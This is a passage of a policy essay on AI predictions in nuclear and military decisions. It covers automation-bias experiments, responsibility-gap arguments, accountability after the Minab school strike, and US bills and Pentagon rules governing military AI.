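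Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and used to be an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that long before AI, bad intelligence officers didn't question where their data came from or brief anyone on the uncertainty. She said AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of its sources. Tian Feng, a Chinese expert formerly at the AI company SenseTime's research institute, told the Global Times that analysts should keep checking information against multiple sources, a practice that also predates AI (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*).

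### How readily people defer

Keating says the ship incident appears to be a textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. That is plausible, but the published facts don't show what the analyst was thinking. Experiments are better evidence of how common this bias is.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice when identifying aircraft. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. If that pattern holds for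 soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could make some of them worse reviewers. However, the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, and the study predates the current models.

In a 2024 study by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants briefly saw aerial images, judged whether each target was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot agree or disagree at random. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their judgement 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, although they knew that the robot could be wrong. The images were hard to remember, which probably made participants more likely to defer to the robot.

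Studies of military officers have mostly asked about their attitudes to AI instead of counting their mistakes, so some of the best evidence on professionals comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
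|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group misread more than half the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Some of those mammograms may have been difficult to read even without the suggestion.

People can also give a model too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023) found that radiologists underweighted AI predictions relative to their own information. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray. An analyst who reads an intercept and then asks a chatbot about it can easily make the same mistake. The two will often agree, but because both rely on the same intercept, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it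 seems.

### Whether explanations and confidence figures help

Developers often try to improve review by having the model explain its answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) tested this on tasks that included judging product reviews and answering law school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and didn't improve the combined performance of the person and the AI.

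Explanations work better when they make the answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help. When a maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong answer easy to spot, people relied less on the AI's wrong answers. In the case of the ship, a link to the manifest line that supposedly listed nuclear components would have let the analyst check the claim directly. A fluent paragraph about the ship's likely purpose would have taken as much work to check as the original claim.

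The evidence on confidence figures is mixed. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked people to predict strangers' incomes with a model's help. Participants who saw the model's confidence sensibly followed the model more when the figure was high, but their final accuracy didn't improve because they knew too little themselves to correct the model where it was unsure. A warning officer with no separate data feed would be in much the same position.

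Chatbots usually express confidence through wording. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions along with answers from an AI search tool. When the answers included first-person doubts like the one in the title, participants agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right. By default, language models tend to have the opposite effect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, found that users overestimated how accurate the models' answers were, and that longer explanations raised users' confidence without making the answers more accurate. The length of a standard intelligence report written by AI could raise a reviewer's confidence in the same way, and its polish and official format may add to the effect.

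*To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues with 199 participants, tested designs that interrupted quick agreement with an AI, for example by making people decide before they saw its answer. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's answers did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a military that chose software by user satisfaction might reject them.

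These experiments are good evidence that having a human reviewer does little to guarantee that AI errors are caught. The exact percentages won't carry over to a warning centre, because almost all of the experiments used tasks with known answers, and participants had no reason to fear for their lives or their country.

### Blind spots in a crisis

The psychologist Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin are concerned with leaders as well as analysts. They argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that current AI systems could contribute to a nuclear war by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation, and overwhelming decision-makers with information.

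Psychologists have described several of these blind spots. One is psychic numbing, in which people feel less for each additional victim, so that a million deaths seem little worse than a hundred thousand. Another is the affect heuristic, in which anger or fear replaces analysis. Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions*, which summarises earlier work by Slovic and Lin, describes a third, the prominence effect, in which people with conflicting aims give too much weight to the one that is easiest to defend. In a war, that is usually national security.

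*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which such biases raised support for nuclear strikes, especially among people with strongly punitive attitudes. Even opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as projected American troop deaths rose. The experiments surveyed the public rather than presidents, but presidents have the same psychology and fewer people to overrule them.

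AI could make these biases worse. A planning tool might list American losses and enemy civilian deaths in separate columns for each option, and even accurate figures could steer a leader towards the option that is easiest to defend. A language model that adapts to its user might give an angry leader more reasons to retaliate. A leader who receives 40 assessments in ten minutes will probably read the summary, or the assessment that confirms an existing belief. Saltini's tabletop exercises also suggested a preference for confirming information.

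Experiments support the claim that biased people make poor nuclear choices. The claim that AI advice makes those choices worse is mostly inference so far, and the advice might improve them instead.

### Catching human errors

The title of AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* places the danger with humans. If people are the weak point, a model could review their work. It could flag a report that depends on a single source, a satellite image that is three years old, or launchers that an adversary also moved during last year's exercise. Software that listed every fact against the 1984 American estimate of Soviet fears might have helped.

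Keating reports that outdated data probably led to the American strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war, which killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Palantir, whose Maven software helped coordinate that day's strikes, responded with upgrades meant to make the system recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. Software should be good at finding outdated data, but introducing an upgrade does not show that it works.

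Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. These losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to decide between options. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to make the results worse, often because they couldn't tell when to overrule it.

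The usefulness of an AI reviewer depends on what people do with the assessments it flags. Suppose staff write 1,000 assessments, of which 100 are wrong. A model flags 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the 900 right ones. If the staff recheck all 150 against the original sources and always reach the correct answer, the number of errors falls from 100 to 40. If they accept every flag without checking, they fix 60 errors and introduce 90, which leaves 130.

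A good test would measure both effects. Researchers could put officers through simulated crises, planting some errors in the human reports and others in the AI's output. They would randomly assign teams to work alone, with AI, or with an additional human reviewer who has the same time as the AI. The third group matters because another person might catch as many errors as the AI. Researchers should count false confirmations of an attack separately from missed attacks, since an overall average could hide an increase in either. The European Leadership Network (2026) has tried out a prototype nuclear crisis simulation with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs, which could serve as a starting point.

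Intelligence agencies could supplement such exercises with records of everyday work, when nobody expects a test. They could record how often AI caught a human error that somebody later confirmed, and how often a human caught an AI error. If the ship report was one of several similar mistakes, the agencies already have cases for one of these two counts.

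## Who answers for a wrong prediction

The third step of the complaint about AI predictions is that nobody answers for them when they are wrong. Human review may not solve this. A person who approves a false warning can be questioned about that decision, but they may have had no way to spot the error, and the people who could have prevented it may never have to explain themselves.

### What accountability requires

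*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify some conduct. The forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences ranging from bad publicity to criminal penalties. The forum doesn't have to impose any, but without the possibility of consequences the actor is only volunteering information.

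The false alarms of June 1980 meet this definition. NORAD had to explain them to two senators and to Congress's auditors, who published their findings, and Congress controlled its budget. The same episode shows how accountability differs from four related ideas:

| Idea | Meaning | In the 1980 alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Something brought the harm about | The faulty chip did, but a chip can't explain itself |
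| Blame | Someone did wrong and has no good excuse | Perhaps nobody deserved any, since chips sometimes fail |
| Legal liability | The law requires someone to pay or accept punishment | Congress could demand an explanation without it |
| Traceability | Records let investigators reconstruct what happened | NORAD had kept no records of earlier false messages, but still had to explain the alarms |

Defence ministries often offer traceability when critics ask for accountability. A forecasting system could log every input, model version and output, along with the name of everyone who read each output. Investigators could then replay the whole sequence after a false alarm. But nobody would be accountable if the log were secret, the contractor had no duty to testify and no committee had the right to ask questions. Bovens makes the same point about transparency, which helps a forum do its work but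 doesn't guarantee that any particular forum will examine the published information. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a definition that requires establishing the facts, applying standards to the conduct and being able to punish it.

Bovens distinguishes at least five kinds of accountability forum. For warning software, they might be a congressional committee (political), a court (legal), the GAO (administrative), a body of fellow engineers (professional) and campaign groups (social). Secrecy shuts out campaign groups almost completely. The professional forum is also weak, because most software developers have no licence that they could lose for negligence, as a doctor could. Accountability therefore depends mainly on politicians, courts and auditors.

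### The responsibility-gap argument

Philosophers have mostly asked who is to blame for a machine's mistake. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with how responsibility is usually divided between a machine's maker and its user. Whoever lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house during normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects a candle to do that. Users have control over a product because they know from its instructions, written or understood, what it will do.

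A machine that learns upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts its own program as it learns the traffic patterns of an office building. One day an executive waits half an hour for it on the 34th floor and misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its program since delivery. The building's owner had even less control over the lift.

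*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies similar reasoning to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering, and asks who could be put on trial. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and they could not predict what it would learn. The commander sent it into battle but didn't choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, because punishment has to make the guilty party suffer. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to bear responsibility themselves.

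Together, the two papers give this argument:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they could foresee and control what caused it.
2. Nobody could foresee or control this particular output of a learned model.
3. So nobody is to blame for the harm that the output caused.
4. Fighting a war justly requires that someone bears responsibility for the deaths in it.
5. So it is wrong to fight a war with such systems.

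The last two steps come from Sparrow. Matthias thought it was unrealistic to give up learning machines, and wanted law and moral practice to adapt to them.

Writing about weapons that choose their own targets, Sparrow accepted that human approval of every attack would, for a while, avoid the problem of who is responsible. But he added that a version of the problem returns when the human relies on a machine's judgement. His example is a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. If a wrong icon leads the pilot to shoot down a friendly aircraft, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible. A president who reads an AI forecast of an adversary's intentions is in much the same position.

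Matthias's argument fits nuclear software that keeps learning after delivery, as the lift in his example and an agent with a memory do, better than it fits a classifier that nobody retrains. The classifier's makers can at least study it, though Matthias counts its unreadable parameters as a loss of control too.

### Four gaps and many hands

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people use "responsibility gap" for four separate problems. They illustrate them with cars, hospitals and welfare offices, but each has a nuclear equivalent:

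- A culpability gap exists when something goes badly wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. A forecast might cause a false alert although its developers, testers and users all took reasonable care.
- A moral accountability gap exists when people can't explain their own actions to one another. An analyst might tell a colleague that the risk of attack has doubled, but have no idea why the model thinks so.
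- A public accountability gap exists when officials can't explain their decisions to a public forum. This can happen when the choices that matter move from officers, whom Congress can question, to a contractor's data scientists, whom it hardly knows about.
- An active responsibility gap exists when people don't recognise or can't fulfil their duty to prevent harm. A developer might consider nuclear risk to be the customer's business. An officer might know the rules perfectly well but lack the training, or the nerve, to resist a superior who wants to use the software anyway.

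Matthias and Sparrow mostly discuss culpability, whereas the complaint about nuclear predictions is mostly about public accountability. Their argument could therefore be sound without supporting that complaint.

These gaps can arise without AI. Political scientists have written since 1980 about "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders can't tell who did what. Officials also often leave before anyone sees the results of a policy. Bovens writes that an organisation's conduct is often the product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". AI makes this worse because it involves data suppliers, model developers and software firms as well, and none of them can fully explain the model.

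According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, culpability gaps cause practical problems. People who expect to have a good excuse have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

### Whether somebody is responsible after all

The weakest premise is that blame requires foreseeing the particular harm. A drunk driver can't foresee which pedestrian the car will hit, or whether it will hit anyone, but we blame the driver for taking the risk. Similarly, people who put an intent-forecasting model into service can't foresee its particular errors, but they know that nobody could test it on real preparations for nuclear attack, and they can answer for using it anyway. Matthias allows that a manufacturer could be responsible for selling a dangerous type of lift without proper warnings, though he considers that a different question from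 who is responsible for what the lift did.

This reply doesn't cover reasonable risks. Suppose officials deploy a model because the old software raised twice as many false alarms, and the new model then makes a disastrous mistake. The officials took a defensible risk. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept such cases. Bridges sometimes collapse even though every engineer took proper care, and society tolerates that if the engineers made the risk as low as they could. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that nobody has settled what proper care means for AI. Bridge builders have standards based on long experience, but there is no such experience with AI forecasts in nuclear crises.

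Commanders could also be held responsible because of their role, regardless of what they foresaw. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* argues that the military chain of command solves Sparrow's problem because it already distributes responsibility among people at different levels. Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* proposes "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* adds that courts have long dealt with people who use others to commit crimes, and have doctrines that might extend to machines. Those doctrines fit a commander who sends out a robot to kill civilians better than one who believes a false forecast.

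Sparrow replies that it is unfair to punish officers for something they could not control. He considers a comparison with artillery, where a commander accepts that some shells will land off target, but thinks it fails for weapons that really choose their own targets. A forecasting model, however, chooses no targets and has no aims of its own, so a commander who relies on one is much more like the artillery commander than a commander of autonomous weapons is. It is also less unfair to make an officer explain a decision, and perhaps lose a post, than to send them to prison.

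Making people answer for a prediction because of their role also doesn't give them any means of preventing the error. *AI In The Line Of Fire* imagines a system called Prometheus that advises a president to set off a tactical nuclear weapon under the sea as a warning. Prometheus estimates a 73.7% chance that this will deter the adversary and a 14.2% risk of escalation. The article insists that humans remain accountable as the ultimate decision-makers, and recommends transparency, agreed values and training to make that possible. But there is no record of similar explosions against which anyone could check either figure, and making the president answer for the result would not provide one.

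A state can answer for a mistake even when no individual is held responsible. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The Navy disciplined nobody. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability. American taxpayers funded the payment, which did little to show the families who had made the mistake.

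The advantage of what Bovens calls corporate accountability is that a forum can go straight to the organisation without working out which official did what. It has limits even in peacetime. When Bovens wrote, Norway, Denmark and Ireland were the only European countries he listed that accepted criminal liability for central government. After a nuclear war, there might be no state left to pay compensation, and no amount would be enough.

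### A false forecast, from data supplier to president

A hypothetical case shows how these replies work together. During a dispute at sea, an adversary's mobile missile launchers leave their bases. An AI model estimates a 59% chance of a nuclear attack within three days. The president puts American bombers on alert. The adversary notices and readies its missiles, and both sides stand down after two frightening days.

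The lack of an attack doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but investigators can find faults in the way the model reached the figure without knowing the adversary's intentions. Suppose they find three:

- The company that supplied the satellite data had not marked which past launcher movements were exercises.
- The developer had trained the model mostly on conventional wars, in which such movements usually came before an attack.
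- The integrator, the firm that connected the model to the military's data, had fed it two reports based on the same satellite image, and the model treated them as separate evidence.

If the model should have forecast 5%, and each of the three faults tripled the odds, the forecast rose to 14%, then 32%, and finally 59%. None of the faults would have caused much alarm alone.

Suppose that staff brief the president on any forecast above 50%. Correcting any one of the faults would have left the figure at 32%, so the alert would not have happened without all three. Each company can then fairly hear that its mistake caused the alert. But if staff had briefed the president on anything above 30%, correcting one fault would have made no difference, and each company could truthfully say that the briefing would have taken place anyway. The companies' conduct is identical in both versions. Causal responsibility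 is therefore a poor guide to who should answer, and it is better to ask what each person could know and change:

| Who | Could know | Could change | Could have to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | That the data didn't separate exercises from other movements | The labels | Why it sold the data without them |
| Model developer | That the training data contained hardly any nuclear crises | The training data and the warnings to users | Why it offered the model for this purpose |
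| Integrator | That both reports came from one image | The data connections | Why nobody traced the reports to their source |
| Tester | That there were no past nuclear attacks to test the model on | The tests and the report, but not the decision to field the model | What the results could and couldn't support |
| Certifier | Everything in the tester's report | Whether the model enters service, and for which uses | Why an untestable use received approval |
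| Analyst | That the launchers also moved during last year's exercise | The wording of the briefing | Why the briefing gave 59% without any doubts |
| Commander | That the 50% rule relied on a model nobody could validate | The rule, and the advice to the president | Why one figure was enough to trigger the briefing |
| President | What the briefing said, and whatever questions brought out | The order | Why the order followed from the evidence |

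The integrator made the clearest mistake, which was to count one image twice. This was ordinary carelessness that a diagram of the data sources would have revealed, so nothing about machine learning excuses it. The tester did the job properly and deserves no blame. If the developer clearly warned buyers about the training data, then by Sparrow's reasoning the responsibility shifts to the people who used the model anyway.

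The certifier knew that nobody could test the model for this purpose and had the power to refuse it, so the certifier probably has more to explain than anyone except the president. The president had the most power but knew the least about the software. Under what Bovens calls hierarchical accountability, the president would take all the blame in public and the others would answer to their own superiors. Bovens considers it fairer to judge each person by their own contribution, but that requires an investigation that can separate those contributions.

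Suppose instead that investigators find no faults. The data were clearly labelled, the training was as good as anyone could make it, the reports were independent, and the model still produced 59% for reasons nobody can discover. Matthias would then be right that nobody is to blame for the figure, but people could still be held accountable for their decisions. A committee could ask the certifier why the model was in service, the analyst why the briefing relied on it, and the commander why the rule existed.

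Whether the supplier, developer and integrator would have to answer in practice depends on institutions. They are private companies, and their contracts may not require them to explain anything. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite American states that bought software to allocate welfare benefits, where some contractors could not or would not say why it had failed.

### The school in Minab

The American strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war is a real test of such institutions. Erfan (2026) writes in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds.

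Most of what the public knows about the causes of the Minab school strike comes from officials who described an unreleased Pentagon review to reporters. Erfan, who writes a partisan newsletter, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cites flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. The newsletter's headline gives AI a larger role than its text, which lists AI as one cause among several. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on their targets was out of date. Press TV is Iran's state broadcaster and has a strong motive to stress American guilt, though the reporting is CNN's.

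The companies involved have said little that would settle who was responsible. Palantir says there is no evidence that its Maven software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, June 2026).

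These statements could all be true. Maven may have worked as its designers intended while officers relied on it too heavily, and a human may have approved the strike based on an old image. But the account is still incomplete. Anthropic can't explain its model's part in the strike if it doesn't know whether the model had one. Military secrecy may excuse Anthropic, but then somebody inside the military has to be able to give the explanation.

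The forums have been slow. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post), which also relays CNN's reporting, says that an independent investigation began in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress called for the results on 13 July. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026).

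In Bovens's terms, some actors have a duty to explain themselves and some forums have the right to question them, but there has been no public explanation or judgement yet. Members of Congress may have learned more in private. The upgrades to Maven that Keating describes may well prevent a similar mistake, but without the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the upgrades address what went wrong.

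Over-reliance on AI is only part of what went wrong, and perhaps a small part. An old image in a paper file could have misled a human planner just as badly. But Maven helped the military strike about 1,000 targets in a day, which left less time to question each one.

### What is different about nuclear decisions

The Minab strike left a ruined school that journalists could investigate, and Congress was still able to ask about it. After a false nuclear forecast, there might be no such site and no Congress to ask questions, which would make it harder to hold anyone accountable.

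The American president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, so no institution can demand a justification before the order. Afterwards, Congress could impeach the president and voters could choose someone else. Courts could do less, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their core constitutional powers, which may include ordering a nuclear strike.

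Concentrating authority in one person makes it clear who gave the order, but not who answers for the prediction behind it. In the invented case, seven other people or organisations handled that prediction. A president could truthfully say that the briefing gave a 59% chance of attack.

Secrecy keeps outsiders from identifying most of the people they could ask about the forecast figure. If the forecast leads to a secret alert, outsiders may not even know there is anything to explain. Only officials and members of Congress with the right clearances can ask, and few of them have the technical staff to judge the answers.

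If the forecast leads to nuclear war, the people who could answer for it may be dead, and Congress, the courts, the contractor's offices and the log could all be gone. Victims in the other country would have no forum in the United States even if these institutions survived, although Sparrow thinks that relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The threat of a later hearing would do little to restrain a leader who believes missiles are about to arrive.

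Most of this applies to human estimates as well. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board could criticise the 1984 estimate of Soviet fears because no war had followed, and the public waited another 25 years to read its report. In nuclear matters, forums learn mostly from near misses, such as the 1980 alarms. The false report about a Chinese ship was a conventional equivalent. Treating such events as seriously as accidents would give investigators cases to study and people to question, who may not survive a nuclear war.

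Forums also have to be careful about which mistakes they punish. Suppose an officer expects to be punished 99 times as severely for dismissing a real attack as for passing on a false alarm. If the officer wanted only to avoid punishment, they would pass on every warning with more than a 1% chance of being real, because at 1% the expected punishments are equal (0.01 × 99 = 0.99 × 1). The KGB officers who reported alarming signs they didn't believe were responding to similar incentives. Passing on so many doubtful warnings would be dangerous for a state whose forces could survive a first strike, so a forum there should also ask officers to account for false alarms.

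### Answering before use

There may be no forum after a nuclear war, so people have to answer for a prediction system before anyone relies on it. This seems to conflict with Bovens's definition of accountability as something that happens after the fact, but he notes that some parliaments, particularly Denmark's through its European affairs committee, make ministers explain their positions before European meetings. A minister who fails to convince them may have to change course. A forum can also judge the buying, testing and approval of a model in the ordinary way, because these are finished before a crisis begins.

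For the invented forecasting model, the certifier might have had to appear before a closed session of a congressional committee, with cleared technical staff present. The committee could ask:

1. Which decisions could this model's forecasts influence?
2. What evidence supports using it for those decisions, and what has nobody been able to test?
3. Can the same piece of intelligence reach the model by two routes?
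4. What happens if it is badly wrong, and who would notice?
5. Who can switch it off, and who has to justify keeping it on?

The question about two routes might well have exposed the integrator's mistake months before the crisis. The committee would also need the power to refuse money for the model or restrict its use, because otherwise it could only listen to the certifier. The contracts could require the three companies to answer the same questions before they are paid.

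Commanders and presidents can also answer for their decisions before a crisis. A superior could require a commander to justify the 50% rule while there is time to change it. A president could decide during an exercise how much weight to give an AI forecast, and explain the decision to a few leaders of Congress. The president would still have sole authority in the crisis, but would know beforehand which figures nobody could vouch for.

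This would also help with the active responsibility gap, since people who know in advance what they will have to explain have a reason to learn about it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to go further and aim for "meaningful human control", in which the whole system of people and machines responds to the relevant human reasons and suits the abilities of the people in it. A system that gives an analyst two minutes to check a forecast from a hundred sources would fail that standard, regardless of the analyst's formal duties.

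Advance accountability can become a formality. A busy committee may approve whatever officials submit, and an official who signs for 40 systems a year may read none of the reports. The forums also depend on independent testers, and the Pentagon's operational test office has lost most of its posts. Even a diligent committee can't anticipate every error, so it can judge whether using the model is a reasonable risk, but not whether the model's forecast in a future crisis will be right.

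An official could give a reasonable account of detection software by presenting results from test launches, a list of known weaknesses and a separate radar feed as a check. An official who wanted to show the president forecasts of an adversary's intentions would have to admit that nobody can show the forecasts work. The committee might still let the model suggest facts for analysts to check, since the analysts could then answer for their findings.

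## Laws and agreements on AI in nuclear decisions

Officials are more likely to justify a prediction system before a crisis if a rule requires it. Governments have made several rules and promises about AI and nuclear weapons, but most concern the order to launch. To help prevent harm from wrong predictions, a rule must cover the software that informs a decision, require evidence that it works, and name someone accountable for it.

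### The Pentagon's own rules

In February 2020 the US defence department adopted five principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They apply to all of the department's AI, including weapons and systems that classify missiles or forecast intent. Traceability requires methods and data sources that auditors can examine. Reliability requires each system to have explicitly defined uses and to be tested for them throughout its service. Governability requires that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

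Applied strictly, the reliability principle would keep forecasts of nuclear attack from the president, because nobody can test a model for that use. But the principles don't specify how much testing is enough or which "personnel" are responsible. In the hypothetical case of the 59% forecast, the tester, the analyst and the commander would all count as personnel, but the three companies might not.

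The principles are only policy, so a defence secretary can change them without asking Congress. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the department put speed first and told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. It is unclear how much the principles still affect decisions about whether to field a system.

Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, is more specific. It requires realistic testing, senior review of certain weapons, and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that the Arms Control Association says has lacked a clear definition. But the directive covers weapons, mainly those that can select and attack targets without further human action, and warning software doesn't attack anything. The chatbot behind the false report about a Chinese ship didn't control a weapon either, although its error nearly led to an armed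 boarding.

### What Congress has enacted

The annual defence act for 2025 includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, such as the checks that an order is genuine and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the president's decision. These safeguards protect orders passing from the president to the weapons, but a false forecast would reach the president from sensors and analysts before any order was given. The statement requires no tests and makes no official answerable.

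Part of the 2026 act is more relevant to AI predictions, though it doesn't mention nuclear weapons. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*, the heads of intelligence agencies must track the AI their agencies buy or build and evaluate it, including its efficacy, safety and accountability. The act also requires testing standards and benchmarks for models that anyone can use, such as ChatGPT. These duties matter because intelligence agencies write most estimates of an adversary's intentions. Tech Policy Press calls the framework threadbare compared with the Biden White House's 2024 guidance. An agency could test a model thoroughly on everyday questions and still have no evidence about its forecasts of nuclear attack.

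### The Senate committee's text

In 2023, members of both parties in Congress introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*. The bill would have denied federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with certain autonomous systems, but it never became law.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar ban into its draft of the defence act for 2027. The draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", the Arms Control Association reports. Hardly anyone wants a machine to make that decision, but the ban would still be useful because a later defence secretary could not drop a statute the way they could drop a policy. The ban would not cover predictions. The president could base a decision on a model's report of an attack, its estimate of an 80% chance of another and its ranking of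 the responses, and still comply.

The draft's broader rules for military AI would require that people be able to supervise systems, stop them and take manual control. Systems would also have to keep records of target selection data and logic. Such records would help investigators, but the "logic" of a trained model is mostly its parameters, which nobody can read. A log of the system's inputs, its outputs and what the operator did next would be more useful.

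The draft would require the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that systems work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. In 1980 NORAD could only guess how many false messages its equipment produced in a year, so a repository would be an improvement if it had to cover warning and intelligence software.

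It is hard to tell whether that software would be covered. The committee's text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill applies its reviews to autonomous weapons and to "artificial intelligence capabilities", and it puts a capability in the higher of two risk levels if its failure would severely affect a mission. A missile classifier clearly fits that description. But the bill also exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Oddly, this exemption appears in a list of types of autonomous weapon. Pentagon lawyers could argue either that it frees all warning and planning software from the reviews or that it has nothing to do with such software.

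The answer also matters for testing, because the bill's testing duties apply only to systems that its general policy covers. The test office would have to carry out those duties whichever purchasing route the Pentagon had used. Most fast-track purchases now bypass the office, and the bill would change that for covered systems if the office had enough people to do the work.

Under the same bill, a review would be valid for three years and would also cover any "substantially similar variant". A supplier could claim that a retrained model is such a variant, although retraining can change a model's behaviour on any input. Other clauses partly address this by requiring tests of later changes and a way to detect when the incoming data or the operating environment has changed.

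### Bills that go further

The House Armed Services Committee's version addresses predictions more directly. It would make the Pentagon change Directive 3000.09 to write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, who calls this a "big change". Clark points out that in ordinary planning, many people with different expertise check one another's work. He says software may consider the same factors, but it is almost impossible to see how it reached its choice. The retired general Bill Bender also favours oversight but worries that the rules won't loosen quickly enough as the software improves.

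Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would ban AI from selecting targets for nuclear weapons as well as from launching them. The Senate committee left out the targeting ban. The three proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Predictions | Evidence that the system works | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee | Unclear outside weapon systems | Reviews and realistic tests | Commanders and operators in general |
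| House committee | Covers AI that influences decisions on force | Left to the Pentagon's guidelines | Left to the Pentagon's guidelines |
| Gillibrand | Bans nuclear target selection and covers other uses that the secretary designates | Realistic tests, known failure modes and monitoring | An identified person or chain of people |

How much Gillibrand's targeting ban would prevent depends on what counts as selecting a target. A model that ranks ten missile bases by their value as targets is clearly selecting. But if a model only locates a launcher in a wood and an officer later adds it to the target list, the bill leaves unclear whether the model took part in the selection. Much of the software that worries Shanahan because it makes hidden forces easier to find might therefore remain legal.

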